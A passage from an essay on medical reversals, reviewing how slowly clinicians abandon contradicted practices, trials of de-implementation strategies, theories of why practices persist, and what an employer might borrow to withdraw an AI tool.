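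Use of the three procedures declined at similar rates. On average, use of the catheter fell by about 9% a year, stents by about 10% and vertebroplasty by about 12%. The periods differ, so the similarity may be partly chance, but when use falls by only about a tenth a year, many patients still receive a procedure long after contrary evidence appears. Hormone therapy and blood sugar control are the two exceptions, one declining faster than the three procedures and the other more slowly.

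Doctors don't always respond quickly to a finding of harm. NICE-SUGAR found extra deaths under tight blood sugar control, yet hardly anyone loosened it. In another example, from the review by Niven and colleagues, the FDA added a boxed warning to the stomach drug cisapride, but doctors went on prescribing it as before. A finding of harm may still speed up the response. The two hormone trials concerned the same drugs and many of the same doctors, and use fell much faster after the one that found harm in healthy women. But that trial also received far more attention, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference was due to the finding of harm and how much to the publicity.

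Stronger evidence did not bring faster change either. Catheter use began to fall after an observational study, but tight blood sugar control continued despite contrary evidence from a large randomized trial. In another case from the same review, a randomized trial found no benefit from opening arteries that had stayed completely blocked for days after a heart attack. Cardiologists did not change their practice after the trial, or even after the guidelines changed.

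Money explains part of the pattern. In Florida, the specialists who performed most of the vertebroplasties carried on, while the others cut back sharply. But interventional radiologists had also invented the procedure and believed in it, and their own society had not recommended against it. Ong and colleagues report that even a lead site in one of the 2009 trials kept performing the procedure relatively often. Income clearly does not explain the pattern for blood sugar control. Each glucose test took seven minutes of a nurse's time, according to the Society of Hospital Medicine post, so a unit that loosened its target would have saved work.

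The availability of an alternative is no better as a general explanation. Ultrasound probably sped up the catheter's decline. But units did not adopt the easiest alternative, a looser blood sugar target, which required no new equipment or training. Many women stopped hormones even though little else worked as well for their symptoms.

Two other features are consistent with the fastest and slowest changes. A woman could stop taking hormones by not refilling her prescription, whereas patients in the other four cases depended on a doctor or a unit to change course. However, one of the studies in the review could not show whether patients or doctors had started the decline in hormone use. Blood sugar control, the slowest to change, was the only one of the five practices that hospitals had built into standing protocols. Nurses who follow a protocol do not decide afresh for each patient, so care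 changes only after someone rewrites the protocol. The protocol explanation is plausible, but it relies on a single case, and the study did not record which units had protocols or when they revised them.

We can't tell from five cases, all of them famous, which feature matters most, especially when hormone therapy differs from the others in several ways at once. The review lists 26 studies of practices that nobody made an organized effort to stop, and 23 of these studies found that use fell. However, six of the 23 concern hormone therapy after the same trial, and even a small drop counted as a fall. Niven (2015), in *The De-adoption of Low-value Clinical Practices in Adult Critical Care Medicine*, still judges that waiting for published research to spread is the most common and least successful approach. All 13 studies of active efforts to stop a practice reported a decline, but this is unsurprising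 for nine of them, which concerned drugs that regulators or makers had taken off the market.

### When doctors and patients stop too much

Doctors and patients applied the result well beyond the women and drugs in the trial, so the rapid decline in hormone therapy was not a clear success for evidence. Prescriptions for Premarin, a brand of estrogen taken alone, fell by 33% within a year, while the Women's Health Initiative was still testing estrogen alone. That part of the study continued until 2004 and found more strokes but no significant increase in heart disease. In 2003 the FDA put boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, on the whole group of products.

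The women in the trial were also older than most women who seek help for menopause. Their average age was 63, whereas hot flashes usually begin around 50, according to Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy* (2025). Researchers later divided the results by age and time since menopause. According to *The impact of hormone replacement therapy on cardiovascular health in postmenopausal women*, women who started before 60 or within ten years of menopause had a 41% lower rate of heart disease on estrogen alone than on placebo (95% confidence interval 10% to 62% lower). On the combination, their rate was 24% lower, but the interval ran from 50% lower to 16% higher, so the combination may have had no effect. Women who started more than 20 years after menopause had a higher risk.

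These results support the timing hypothesis, which holds that hormones may protect arteries that are still healthy but harm diseased ones. The evidence is weaker than the trial's main result because researchers compared smaller groups after the fact. But it is enough to show that the average result from 2002 was a poor guide for a woman of 50.

Some researchers think the retreat caused early deaths. *The Mortality Toll of Estrogen Avoidance* (Sarrel et al., 2013) estimated that between 18,601 and 91,610 American women died early from 2002 to 2011 because they did not take estrogen. The wide range shows how uncertain the estimate is. It applies the difference in death rates from the youngest group in the estrogen-only trial to the whole country, and it covers only women in their fifties who had had a hysterectomy, so it excludes those who would have taken the combination. It is safer to claim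 that some women lost relief from symptoms. According to the FDA, about 41 million US women were aged 45 to 64 in 2020, but only about 2 million women of roughly that age received a prescription. Many of the others did not need one, so the gap doesn't show how many went without useful treatment.

The FDA acted on this argument in November 2025 by asking companies to remove heart disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warnings, according to HHS's *FDA Initiates Removal of Black Box Warnings*. It kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining for estrogen-only products that act on the whole body, and it recommended that women begin such treatment before 60 or within ten years of menopause. Two scientific societies supported the change in *Advancing evidence-based regulation*, noting that risk depends on the dose and on how the drug enters the body. For example,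 large studies had found no link between hormone patches and blood clots, and no sign that low-dose vaginal estrogen causes breast cancer to return.

Critics objected to both the process and the claims. Public Citizen, a consumer group that was open to more targeted changes, said the FDA had heard from a panel on which every speaker favored removal. More than 75 clinicians and researchers had signed a letter asking the agency to convene a formal advisory committee first, according to PharmedOut, a Georgetown University project that studies drug marketing. PharmedOut's director, Adriane Fugh-Berman, said removing the box would make women think the risks had gone away.

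The official case also went further than the trial evidence. The HHS fact sheet linked hormone therapy to a 50% lower risk of heart attack, a larger reduction than either treatment achieved in the younger women of the Women's Health Initiative. JoAnn Manson of Harvard, whose work contributed to the original warning, thought that removing it was a good step, but she considered the evidence for broad health benefits less conclusive than the FDA commissioner had made it sound. Her views appear in *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*, a news report republished by the National Center for Health Research. Her reading seems better than the commissioner's. The data justify treating symptoms and advising younger and older women separately, but not a return to prescribing the combination to prevent heart disease.

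The FDA approved removing the boxed warnings from three more menopause patches on October 30, 2026, but warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remained elsewhere in the labels (EconoTimes, *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches*, 2026). The boxed warnings had been in place for more than twenty years. Most women who went through menopause in that time decided whether to use hormone therapy under a warning based largely on data from older women.

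Some claims of overshoot are less well supported. Ong and colleagues argue that patients with spinal fractures died sooner because doctors gave up vertebroplasty and kyphoplasty. The risk of death was 4% higher in 2010–2014 than in 2005–2009, and patients who had either procedure lived longer than those who had neither. But doctors may have chosen healthier patients for the procedures in ways that billing data don't capture. The 4% increase was also already adjusted for which treatment each patient received, so a drop in the number of procedures should not explain it.

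### Contradicted claims that stay in circulation

Doctors who look up a practice after a reversal will find years of papers that support it. In *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (2007), Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis measured how long such support lasts. Two well-known observational studies suggested in 1993 that vitamin E protects against heart disease, and a large randomized trial, HOPE, contradicted them in 2000. The researchers sampled later papers that cited the 1993 studies and judged whether each favored vitamin E. Half of the sampled papers from 2005 still did.

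Two other claims lasted just as well. By the mid-1990s, trials had shown that beta-carotene supplements do not prevent cancer, yet 62.5% of the papers that cited the original claim in 2006 still supported it. The figure was 61.7% for the claim that estrogen protects against Alzheimer's disease, which trials had contradicted more recently. Nearly all of these citations appeared in specialty journals. Papers that also mentioned the contrary trials were less favorable, and the supporters of beta-carotene did not discuss those trials at all. Some authors may therefore not have known about them. Others knew and argued that the trials had tested the wrong patients or doses. Such arguments are sometimes right, as the later work on hormones and age suggests, so a favorable citation is not always a mistake. The estrogen claim has returned in the 2025 HHS fact sheet, which lists a 35% lower risk of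 Alzheimer's disease among the benefits linked to hormone therapy.

Alex Knapp, a student at the University of Chicago, argues in Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* (2026) that AI reference tools, which many doctors now consult, could reproduce this imbalance. Most of these tools search a database for relevant papers, then have a language model write an answer from the results. A standard search ranks papers by how closely their wording and meaning match the question. The ranking does not account for whether a paper is a small case series or a large trial, or whether later work has contradicted it. Shortly after COURAGE, a search on stents for stable chest pain would have returned more papers in favor than against. Knapp cites research in which accuracy fell by up to 20% when the retrieved documents contradicted one another, because the model blended them into one answer without noting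 the conflict.

Knapp suggests giving more weight to recent papers and stronger study designs, and showing users both sides of a dispute. Some tools may already do this. When a reader presented the article to OpenEvidence, a reference tool for clinicians, it described itself as favoring guidelines, major journals and recent work. A tool's description of itself is weak evidence of how it works, and Knapp did not test any product's answers about a real reversal.

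Giving guidelines extra weight would help only once the guidelines had changed. The orthopedic surgeons' academy took a year to recommend against vertebroplasty, and the societies of spine specialists and interventional radiologists did not. Giving recent papers extra weight would not have been enough for vitamin E, because half of the 2005 papers that cited the original studies still favored it. A tool would have to identify the trial that contradicted the earlier studies and give it more weight than the many papers that still cite those studies.

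## Randomized trials of ways to get clinicians to stop

Records of use show that practice sometimes changes quickly after a trial contradicts it and sometimes hardly at all. They are less useful for showing what would speed up that change, because a hospital that makes a special effort to stop a practice may already have been readier to stop. Researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning who receives the effort and who carries on as usual. They usually randomize whole clinics or pharmacies (a "cluster" trial), because patients and doctors who share a building might otherwise pass the advice on to the comparison group.

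### Leaflets for patients and letters from pharmacists

Benzodiazepines are sedatives that doctors prescribe for insomnia and anxiety. In older people they can impair thinking and increase the risk of falls and hip fractures. Many doctors know this but renew the prescriptions anyway. *Reduction of Inappropriate Benzodiazepine Prescriptions Among Older Adults Through Direct Patient Education* (Tannenbaum, Martin and colleagues, 2014) tested whether patients would stop taking the drugs if someone wrote to them directly.

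Their trial, EMPOWER, enrolled 303 people aged 65 to 95 from 30 pharmacies around Montreal. They had taken the drug for about ten years on average. Patients of 15 pharmacies received an eight-page booklet in the mail, and the others received it six months later. The booklet contained a self-test on the risks, evidence of harm, stories of people who had quit, and other ways to treat insomnia and anxiety. It also included a 21-week schedule, drawn in pictures, for cutting down from whole pills to halves and quarters. It asked readers to discuss the plan with a doctor or pharmacist.

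After six months, pharmacy records showed that 27% of the booklet group and 5% of the comparison group had stopped. Roughly one extra person stopped for every four booklets. Another 11% of the booklet group had cut their dose by at least a quarter, as had about 6% of the comparison group.

Of the 123 people interviewed from the booklet group, 71 had tried to stop and 38 of them had succeeded. Among those who tried, 42% had withdrawal symptoms such as insomnia or anxiety. The other 52 did not try, most commonly because a doctor or pharmacist had discouraged them.

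The same research group then tried to persuade doctors as well. *Effect of a Pharmacist-Led Educational Intervention on Inappropriate Medication Prescriptions* (Martin, Tamblyn and colleagues, 2018) describes the D-PRESCRIBE trial, in which pharmacists gave patients a similar brochure. The researchers also encouraged the pharmacists to send each patient's doctor a written opinion explaining why the drug was risky and suggesting safer choices. Quebec already paid pharmacists 19 Canadian dollars for each such opinion. The trial covered 489 patients at 69 pharmacies and four kinds of drug: sedatives, the diabetes drug glyburide, certain anti-inflammatory painkillers, and older antihistamines.

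At six months, 43% of patients in the intervention group had stopped the drug, against 12% in the comparison group. The gap was widest for painkillers and sedatives (about 35 percentage points each) and narrowest for glyburide (17 points). New guidelines against glyburide had appeared around the start of the trial, so some doctors in the comparison group were probably already taking patients off it. Many glyburide users switched to another diabetes drug, so their case is closer to replacement than to stopping.

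There is only weak evidence that the letters to doctors caused the improvement over EMPOWER. Pharmacists sent a letter for only 66% of the patients who completed the trial. Of those patients, 48% stopped, compared with 39% of those whose doctors got no letter, a difference that could be due to chance. Among sedative users who decided against cutting down, only 10% gave discouragement from a doctor or pharmacist as the reason, compared with 33% in EMPOWER. But those two figures come from separate trials, and all the pharmacists had seen the material whether or not they sent it.

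Both trials also relied on volunteers. The pharmacies in EMPOWER had 2,716 customers who looked eligible, and most were not interested. The participants did not know the study was about sedatives, but they were willing to have a researcher visit them at home to talk about medication safety, so a booklet mailed to everyone would probably achieve less.

A later trial supports that suspicion. Humphreys, Hagedorn and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Intervention for Patient-Managed Benzodiazepine Tapering*, turned the booklet into a website and tested it on 161 US military veterans. After six months, 12.2% of those given access had stopped, compared with 2.5% of the others. The effect is in the same direction as in EMPOWER but less than half as large, and only 12 people stopped in total, ten of them in the website group. The two groups did not differ in anxiety, sleep or quality of life. This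 is mildly reassuring about the safety of stopping, but with so few people stopping, the trial could easily have missed an effect on health, good or bad.

### Letters to heavy prescribers

Quetiapine is an antipsychotic that doctors often give to people with dementia to calm agitation, although it is not officially approved for that use. Studies have linked antipsychotics in these patients to falls, strokes and earlier death. In 2015 the agency that runs Medicare identified the 5,055 primary care doctors who prescribed the most quetiapine, about the top 5%. Over six months, it sent a random half of them three letters saying that their prescribing was high compared with their peers and that Medicare was reviewing it. The other half received letters about an unrelated regulation.

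*Reducing Inappropriate Prescribing* (Sacarny, 2018) reports that the warning letters reduced quetiapine prescribing by 11.1% over nine months and 15.6% over two years. Use fell more among patients who had little reason to take the drug than among those who met prescribing guidelines.

Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes*, tracked more than 340,000 of the doctors' dementia patients until the end of 2018. Few trials of this kind followed patients for as long or checked their health as thoroughly. Among patients living at home, the letters reduced days of quetiapine use by 14.8%, and the effect lasted the full period of nearly four years. In nursing homes, the reduction was 6.7% and came mostly in the first year and a half. Patients did not switch to other antipsychotics or sedatives.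 The researchers found no sign of harm in measures that included agitation, depression, hospital stays and deaths.

The letters combined peer comparison with a hint of official scrutiny, so the trial can't separate their effects. Peer comparison does address a real blind spot. In a survey of 1,731 primary care doctors in six countries, over 80% considered overtreatment and overdiagnosis a problem in health care, but only about half saw the problem in their own practice (Raudasoja 2025, *De-implementation of low-value care*). Only one in ten of the doctors approached responded. But *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of trials, found that peer comparison improved practice in only four of seven studies. Two of the three failures were pilots.

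Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested peer comparison without the threat of a review in US primary care practices, where doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds that the drugs can't help. Some doctors received regular emails comparing them with the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. Others had to type a justification whenever they prescribed an antibiotic for such an illness, and the text went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. Both measures reduced unnecessary prescribing. Linder and colleagues (2017) found that it rose again in both groups in the year after the measures ended. The doctors who had received the emails still prescribed fewer unnecessary antibiotics than the comparison group, but the benefit of written justification had largely disappeared. A plausible reason is that the emails changed how doctors saw their own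 habits, whereas the justification requirement worked mainly by making prescribing more of a hassle.

Giving doctors information about individual patients has been less successful. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which prescribing software warned doctors about patients whose drugs put them at risk of falling. Doctors reduced or stopped the drug in about a quarter of cases, but the change in dose did not differ significantly from usual care. In another trial, a team of specialists reviewed older patients' drugs and mailed recommendations to their doctors, which also had no significant effect.

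### Lists of things not to do

The cheapest approach is to publish a list of questionable practices and rely on doctors to read it. The best-known example is Choosing Wisely, a campaign that the American Board of Internal Medicine Foundation launched in 2012. Medical societies each drew up a short list of tests and treatments that doctors and patients should question. The geriatricians' list, for instance, advised against benzodiazepines as a first choice for insomnia in older people.

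Such lists help people agree on targets, but Heus, van Dulmen and colleagues (2023), in *What are Effective Strategies to Reduce Low-Value Care?*, conclude from earlier research that publishing them does not by itself reduce use of the listed practices. They cite a 2021 review of attempts to put Choosing Wisely into practice, in which the most effective attempts combined several measures aimed at clinicians. England's guideline agency, NICE, keeps its own list of "do not do" recommendations. One study reviewed by Niven and colleagues found that reminders about these recommendations, for caesarean sections in women with hepatitis and for certain fertility procedures, were not associated with a change in practice.

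Niven and colleagues concluded that active efforts were most likely to end a practice. This is probably right, but their review provides little support for it, because use fell almost as often without such efforts. Only one of the active efforts was tested in a randomized trial, in which family doctors sent patients a leaflet about cutting down on stomach acid drugs. Use of the drugs fell and the patients' symptoms did not return. Niven and colleagues also called changes in policy and funding the most promising measures, but they found no study in which anyone had cut funding in response to a medical reversal.

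### What the trials show when pooled

Newer reviews cover far more trials. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues, 2025) covers 140 randomized trials and pools the 69 that had enough comparable data. The main results below compare each strategy with doing nothing. "Feedback" means measuring clinicians' use of a practice and reporting it back to them.

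| Measure | Trials | Change in use of the targeted care (95% confidence interval) | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educating clinicians | 11 | −10% (−21% to +2%) | Low |
| Feedback | 6 | −13% (−25% to 0%) | Low |
| Educating patients | 4 | −16% (−51% to +21%) | Low |
| Educating clinicians, with feedback | 20 | −23% (−32% to −13%) | Moderate |
| Educating clinicians and patients | 10 | −30% (−43% to −13%) | Low |
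| Educating clinicians and patients, with feedback | 5 | −34% (−58% to 0%) | Low |

Education with feedback has the best evidence, and more intensive versions worked better than lighter ones. But results varied so much between trials that the reviewers could not rule out failure in a new setting. Their prediction interval, the range in which a future trial's result would probably fall, ran from a 59% cut in the odds of receiving the targeted care to a 30% increase.

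Heus and colleagues reached a similar overall figure with a simpler method. Among 73 trials that reported enough data, the median reduction compared with usual care was 17%, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 7% to 42%. The two reviews differ on whether combining measures helps. Raudasoja and colleagues think several may be necessary for a meaningful effect, whereas Heus and colleagues found little difference between trials of a single measure (15%) and trials of several (20%). The question remains open because few trials compared approaches directly. In those that did, adding education or feedback generally seemed to help.

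Reviews agree more about involving patients. Among the trials Heus and colleagues reviewed, those of efforts aimed at both clinicians and patients had a median reduction of 28%. A meta-analysis, *Engaging patients in de-implementation interventions to reduce low-value clinical care*, also found that patient leaflets and shared decision-making reduce unnecessary care, especially drug treatment in primary care. It left unclear whether they would help in emergency or hospital care, where patients have less time to read and less say. Not all of the wider literature is so positive. Of the 46 systematic reviews in the overview *Effectiveness of de-implementation of low-value healthcare practices*, 15 provided evidence that de-implementation efforts work.

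### Why the results may not apply to a real reversal

Of the 121 trials in the review by Heus and colleagues, only seven aimed to stop a practice, while 113 aimed to reduce it or make it less routine. Antibiotics are still the right treatment for some patients, so a doctor can prescribe fewer of them without having to accept that the treatment was a mistake. After CAST, by contrast, doctors had to give up one use of encainide altogether.

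Researchers have also concentrated on practices that are easy to count. Antibiotics were the target in 54% of the primary care trials and other drugs in 30%. Pharmacies and insurers record every prescription, so these trials are fairly cheap to run. Only four of the 121 trials in the other review concerned surgery. Some drugs are hard to stop, such as sedatives, which cause dependence, but there is little randomized evidence about practices like vertebroplasty, which earn money for the people who perform them. Heus and colleagues found only two trials that used financial measures and none that used regulation, partly because few authorities would change a payment rule at random.

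Most trials were short, with a median follow-up of 287 days in the primary care trials. Only 12 of the 121 trials in the earlier review checked whether the effect lasted after the effort ended. Nine of those compared the effort with usual care, and four of the nine found a lasting effect. The effect of the quetiapine letters lasted for years, but the effect in the antibiotic trial faded within a year.

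Finally, most researchers measured how often a practice was used and assumed that less was better. Of the 140 primary care trials, 14 reported any effect on patients' health, and half of those counted only repeat visits. None of the 14 found harm. But many trials counted all prescriptions of a drug, including the appropriate ones, so a reduction could mean that some patients who needed the drug didn't get it. Use is a surrogate outcome, much as the heartbeat was in CAST. It is a safer one when a good trial has already shown that the practice does harm than when the practice helps some patients.

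### What an employer could copy for an AI tool

These trials studied doctors, pharmacists and patients, so applying their results to an organization whose staff use an AI tool is an inference. It is most reasonable when the organization wants staff to stop using the tool for one task, such as screening job applicants, but keep using it for others, because most of the trials had a similar aim.

Feedback on usage has the closest counterpart in AI. An employer that provides a hosted model can usually see who uses it and how much, and could write to the heaviest users as Medicare wrote to the heaviest prescribers. Deciding what to count is difficult. Medicare could distinguish patients who had a good reason to take quetiapine from those who didn't, but a count of requests to an AI model would combine harmless drafting with the use the employer wants to end. Feedback based on that count might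 discourage both. Quetiapine patients did not move to similar drugs, but staff could easily paste the same work into another chatbot, so the employer should also track the task rather than a single product.

An employer could copy required justification just as easily, by setting the software to request a written reason before it performs a restricted task and to store that reason where a manager or colleague will see it. The antibiotic trial suggests that this would work while the prompt is in place, and that the employer should not remove it after a few good months.

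Default settings are also simple to change. An organization could turn a feature off by default or make an older version the standard choice. The nearest evidence in the reviews comes from changes to how a workplace operates, such as new test-ordering forms or different staff roles. In five trials that relied on such changes alone, the median reduction was 36%, the highest for any target with more than one trial. Five trials of assorted measures are weak evidence, but a default has the practical advantage that nobody needs to remember it. Warning messages look less promising, since trials that included reminders to clinicians had a median reduction of 13%.

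The EMPOWER booklet was the most successful measure in these trials, but it is the hardest to transfer to AI. It worked because the person at risk received the information and could stop taking the pill. A job applicant or benefits claimant often doesn't know that an AI system is involved and usually can't refuse it. The booklet would fit better where the AI's users bear the harm themselves, for example if they are losing a skill. Its tapering schedule would then be worth copying too, since staff who have relied on a tool for years may need to take back the work in stages.

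Most workplaces also have nobody in the pharmacist's position. A pharmacist sees each renewal, knows the evidence, works independently of the prescriber and, in Quebec, could charge for raising an objection. A compliance officer might do a similar job, but only with access to the usage records and enough standing to challenge a department that likes the tool.

None of these measures would be enough for a system that is dangerous in every use. Education with feedback, the best-supported combination, leaves about three-quarters of the targeted care in place. An employer with such a system would do better to cut off access to it. The agency that sent the quetiapine letters did not take that step with its doctors.

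## Theories of why people and institutions keep a harmful practice

Psychologists, sociologists and economists have proposed several explanations for why practices outlast the evidence against them, and each calls for a different remedy. If doctors continue a practice because they haven't heard about a trial, someone should tell them. If they continue because the practice pays well, an insurer could change what it pays. Stopping may also be so difficult or expensive that continuing is the sensible choice, at least for whoever makes the decision.

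### Quitting as adoption in reverse

The sociologist Everett Rogers developed the best-known theory of how innovations spread, drawing on research into farming methods. He argued that people adopt an innovation sooner if it seems better than what they have, suits their needs and is simple to use. They also adopt it sooner if they can try it on a small scale and see how it works for others. Afterward, they look for reassurance that they chose well, and they may give it up if they hear conflicting messages, which Rogers called "discontinuance". He distinguished replacement from "disenchantment", in which people quit because the innovation disappointed them.

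Users easily lose faith in a practice when they can see it fail. Doctors who prescribed flecainide could not see that it was failing, so only information from outside could make them lose faith in the drug.

Eysenbach (2005) pointed out in *The Law of Attrition* that Rogers spent only five pages of a 550-page book on why people quit using innovations. Yet one study he cited found that in any given year as many Wisconsin farmers gave up an innovation as took it up for the first time. Eysenbach found even faster quitting in online health programs. Of 19,607 people who used a depression program on the open internet, only 97 completed all five modules. In a trial of the same program, where research staff contacted the participants, 41 of 182 did. People evidently quit easily when nobody prompts them and nothing else depends on their continuing.

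Consumer surveys support parts of the theory. In *Understanding Post-Adoption Behavior in the Context of Online Services*, Parthasarathy and Bhattacherjee found that people who quit an online service had seen it as less useful from the start and had used it less than people who stayed. Late adopters who quit were more likely to be disappointed than to have found a better service. *Rejection of innovations*, a later British survey by Vrain, Wilson and Andrews, compared 168 people who had given up a digital product or service with 182 who had kept theirs. People gave up services more readily than products, probably because someone who has paid upfront for a product wants to get their money's worth, whereas a subscriber has less to lose. Quitters also tended to know fewer other users.

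This evidence suggests that an AI subscription would be easy to drop, but it comes from consumers who could stop on their own, unlike a nurse following a hospital protocol.

In a 2015 commentary on the study of blood sugar control in intensive care, the physician Frank Davidoff called the abandonment of established practices "undiffusion." In *Implementation and de-implementation*, van Bodegom-Vos, Davidoff and Marang-van de Mheen later examined whether undiffusion is simply diffusion in reverse. They compared two studies of the same orthopedic surgeons, one about adopting recommended care and the other about dropping low-value care. The surgeons who led in adopting care and those who led in dropping it both tended to be younger and more open to new evidence, but they were different people. Departmental priorities and the economics of care hampered stopping, while organizational factors mattered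 only for adoption. The researchers offer these findings as hypotheses. If they hold more widely, the enthusiasts who brought an AI tool into an organization may be the wrong people to lead its removal.

### Attachment to past choices

In *Creating value in health by understanding and overcoming resistance to de-innovation* (2015), Peter Ubel and David Asch argue that clinicians often find it harder to give up old practices than to adopt new ones. They examined disputes over screening for breast and prostate cancer and testing for sleep disorders, and concluded that psychological biases, as well as gaps in the data, kept these disputes going. They recommend that guideline committees include members with competing biases, and that clinicians ask how their own experience affects their reading of the evidence. They also warn against "indication creep", the spread of a treatment into untested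 uses, such as the use of flecainide for benign extra heartbeats.

Interviews with doctors suggest the same thing. *The physician's experience of changing clinical practice* quotes one physician as saying that "it's easier to introduce something new than to take out something old." In *Just the way we always did it*, a study of routine anesthesia care for cataract surgery, ophthalmologists said that colleagues might hesitate to change without data to justify it. Expecting such data puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to stop, even if the practice never had good evidence behind it. Still, interviews reveal only the reasons people recognize and are willing to give.

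Barry Staw, an organizational psychologist, looked for a less conscious reason in a 1976 experiment. Participants played the financial chief of a struggling company with $10 million to invest in one of two product lines. Some chose the line themselves, and others read that a predecessor had chosen it. They then saw five years of results showing that the chosen line had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two lines. People put far more money into a failing line if they had picked it themselves. Staw called this escalation of commitment. The usual explanation is that people invest more to justify their earlier decision, to themselves or to others.

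Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) gave the scenario to 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more participants than in the original, and found no escalation. Participants instead put more into the line that was doing better. However, the team did not ask participants to justify their first choice, as Staw had, and doing so may have strengthened their commitment to it. FORRT's record of replications of Staw's study, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists only one other attempt, with a mixed outcome. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports partial support. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the methods of experimental economics and found that responsibility changed how people reacted to bad news when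 the news came with a financial loss.

Past effort can also make people stick with a poor choice. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had participants work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. The worse lottery was kept by 23% of participants. Only about a third of the effect came from the general tendency to overvalue what one already owns. Most people switched, so the sunk cost effect alone can't explain why nearly a whole profession would carry on with a harmful practice.

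If responsibility does cause escalation, someone other than the original decision-maker should decide whether to continue. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon) tested this in a working organization and found conditional support. The measure costs little, so an organization could reasonably adopt it for AI systems even though the evidence is mixed.

*How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, by Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, reports newer experiments in which some mistakes that innovation managers recalled or imagined affected their later choices. Managers who had dropped a promising project too soon expected to regret dropping the next one, and those who focus on gains then put more into a failing project. Managers who had persisted too long expected to regret persisting again, and some of them put less into a failing project. An organization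 that withdraws an AI system and later learns that it was harmless may therefore be slower to withdraw the next one.

### Income and political influence

Specialists and manufacturers also earn money from wasteful care. *De adopting Low Value Care* (2020) names evidence, eminence and economics as the forces that govern whether doctors drop a practice, and cites an estimate that low-value care costs the United States $67 billion a year. That is about $200 per American, too little for most people to campaign about, but low-value care provides a large part of some specialists' and manufacturers' income. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups with much at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. By that reasoning, specialists who profit from a practice would usually succeed in keeping it.

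In 2002, a trial found that a common operation for arthritis of the knee worked no better than a sham procedure. *Selective Hearing* (Howard, David and Hockenberry, 2016) used records of every such procedure in Florida from 1998 to 2010. Surgeons operated less after the trial, but the decline was smaller in surgery centers that physicians owned. The evidence and the operation were the same everywhere, so money is a more convincing explanation for the difference here than in a comparison of different treatments. Some of the difference could still come from belief, since doctors who invest in surgery centers may also believe more strongly in surgery. Operations did decline in the physician-owned centers, which shows that a financial interest can slow the response to evidence without blocking it.

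The same trial led the political scientist Eric Patashnik and two colleagues to ask why governments don't step in when doctors fail to regulate themselves. In their book, they blame partisanship, political incentives and the authority of physicians, according to Brown University's *Research explains lack of evidence for some health care treatments* (2017). The persistence of tight blood sugar control showed that neither income nor politics explains every case.

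### Technologies that become harder to leave

The economist W. Brian Arthur's 1989 paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* shows how a worse technology can win without anyone being biased or corrupt. In his model, half of adopters prefer technology A and half prefer technology B, but each adopter makes the technology they choose more attractive to the next. For example, users learn from one another, and other companies build compatible products.

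Suppose people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some value A 10 points more than B, the others value B 10 points more than A, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds one point to its value. Once B is more than 10 adopters ahead, even people who prefer A choose B, so its lead grows with every arrival. That lead may have begun with the chance order in which people arrived. Suppose a study then shows that B is 20 points worse than everyone thought. If B is already more than 30 adopters ahead, every newcomer still chooses it. Everyone would be better off if they all switched to A, but nobody gains by switching alone.

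Scholars dispute how often this happens. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived a faster rival because typists had already learned it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the history in 1990 and found little good evidence that the rival was faster. A related argument in sociology, which does not depend on a technical advantage, is that organizations copy one another, so a practice becomes harder to abandon as more of them share it. *Deinstitutionalization revisited* notes that this conflicts with another idea from the same school, that practices people take for granted naturally decay.

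David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, added the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms well enough to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, other things depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was lead in gasoline, which engine makers and oil refiners had both designed around. In 2021, the UN Environment Programme announced that the last country had stopped selling leaded gasoline for cars, about a century after sales began.

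Collingridge supported the idea with case studies, and it is best read as a warning about a common pattern. Neither the early ignorance nor the late difficulty is inevitable. Researchers could have run a trial like CAST before doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions, so some early ignorance is a choice. Late changes also vary in difficulty. The developer of a hosted AI model can still switch it off after years of use, although a customer that has reorganized its work around the model may struggle to do without it. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can correct easily if they turn out to be mistaken.

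In *An Exploration of Organizational Level Information Systems Discontinuance Intentions* (2011), Brent Furneaux and Michael Wade modeled what leads a customer organization to replace a software system and what leads it to keep one. They tested the model by surveying senior technology managers. Managers were more likely to plan a replacement if the system lacked capabilities they needed or if support was hard to get, and less likely if it was closely connected to other systems. The amount already invested in the system made no significant difference.

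That last result counts against Staw's account of escalation, at least for organizations. It also suggests that the number of systems connected to an AI tool is a better guide than its purchase price to how hard it will be to remove. But the survey measured intentions to replace a system, not intentions to give up a harmful one that has no replacement.

### How likely must harm be before stopping pays?

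A simple calculation shows how much the cost of stopping can matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real system. Suppose an organization isn't sure whether an AI system is harmful. With probability p the system does net harm H every month, and otherwise it does net good B every month. Stopping costs S once, and the organization looks T months ahead. If it continues, the expected result is:

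T × [(1 − p) × B − p × H]

If it stops, the result is −S. Stopping is better when:

p > (B + S/T) / (H + B)

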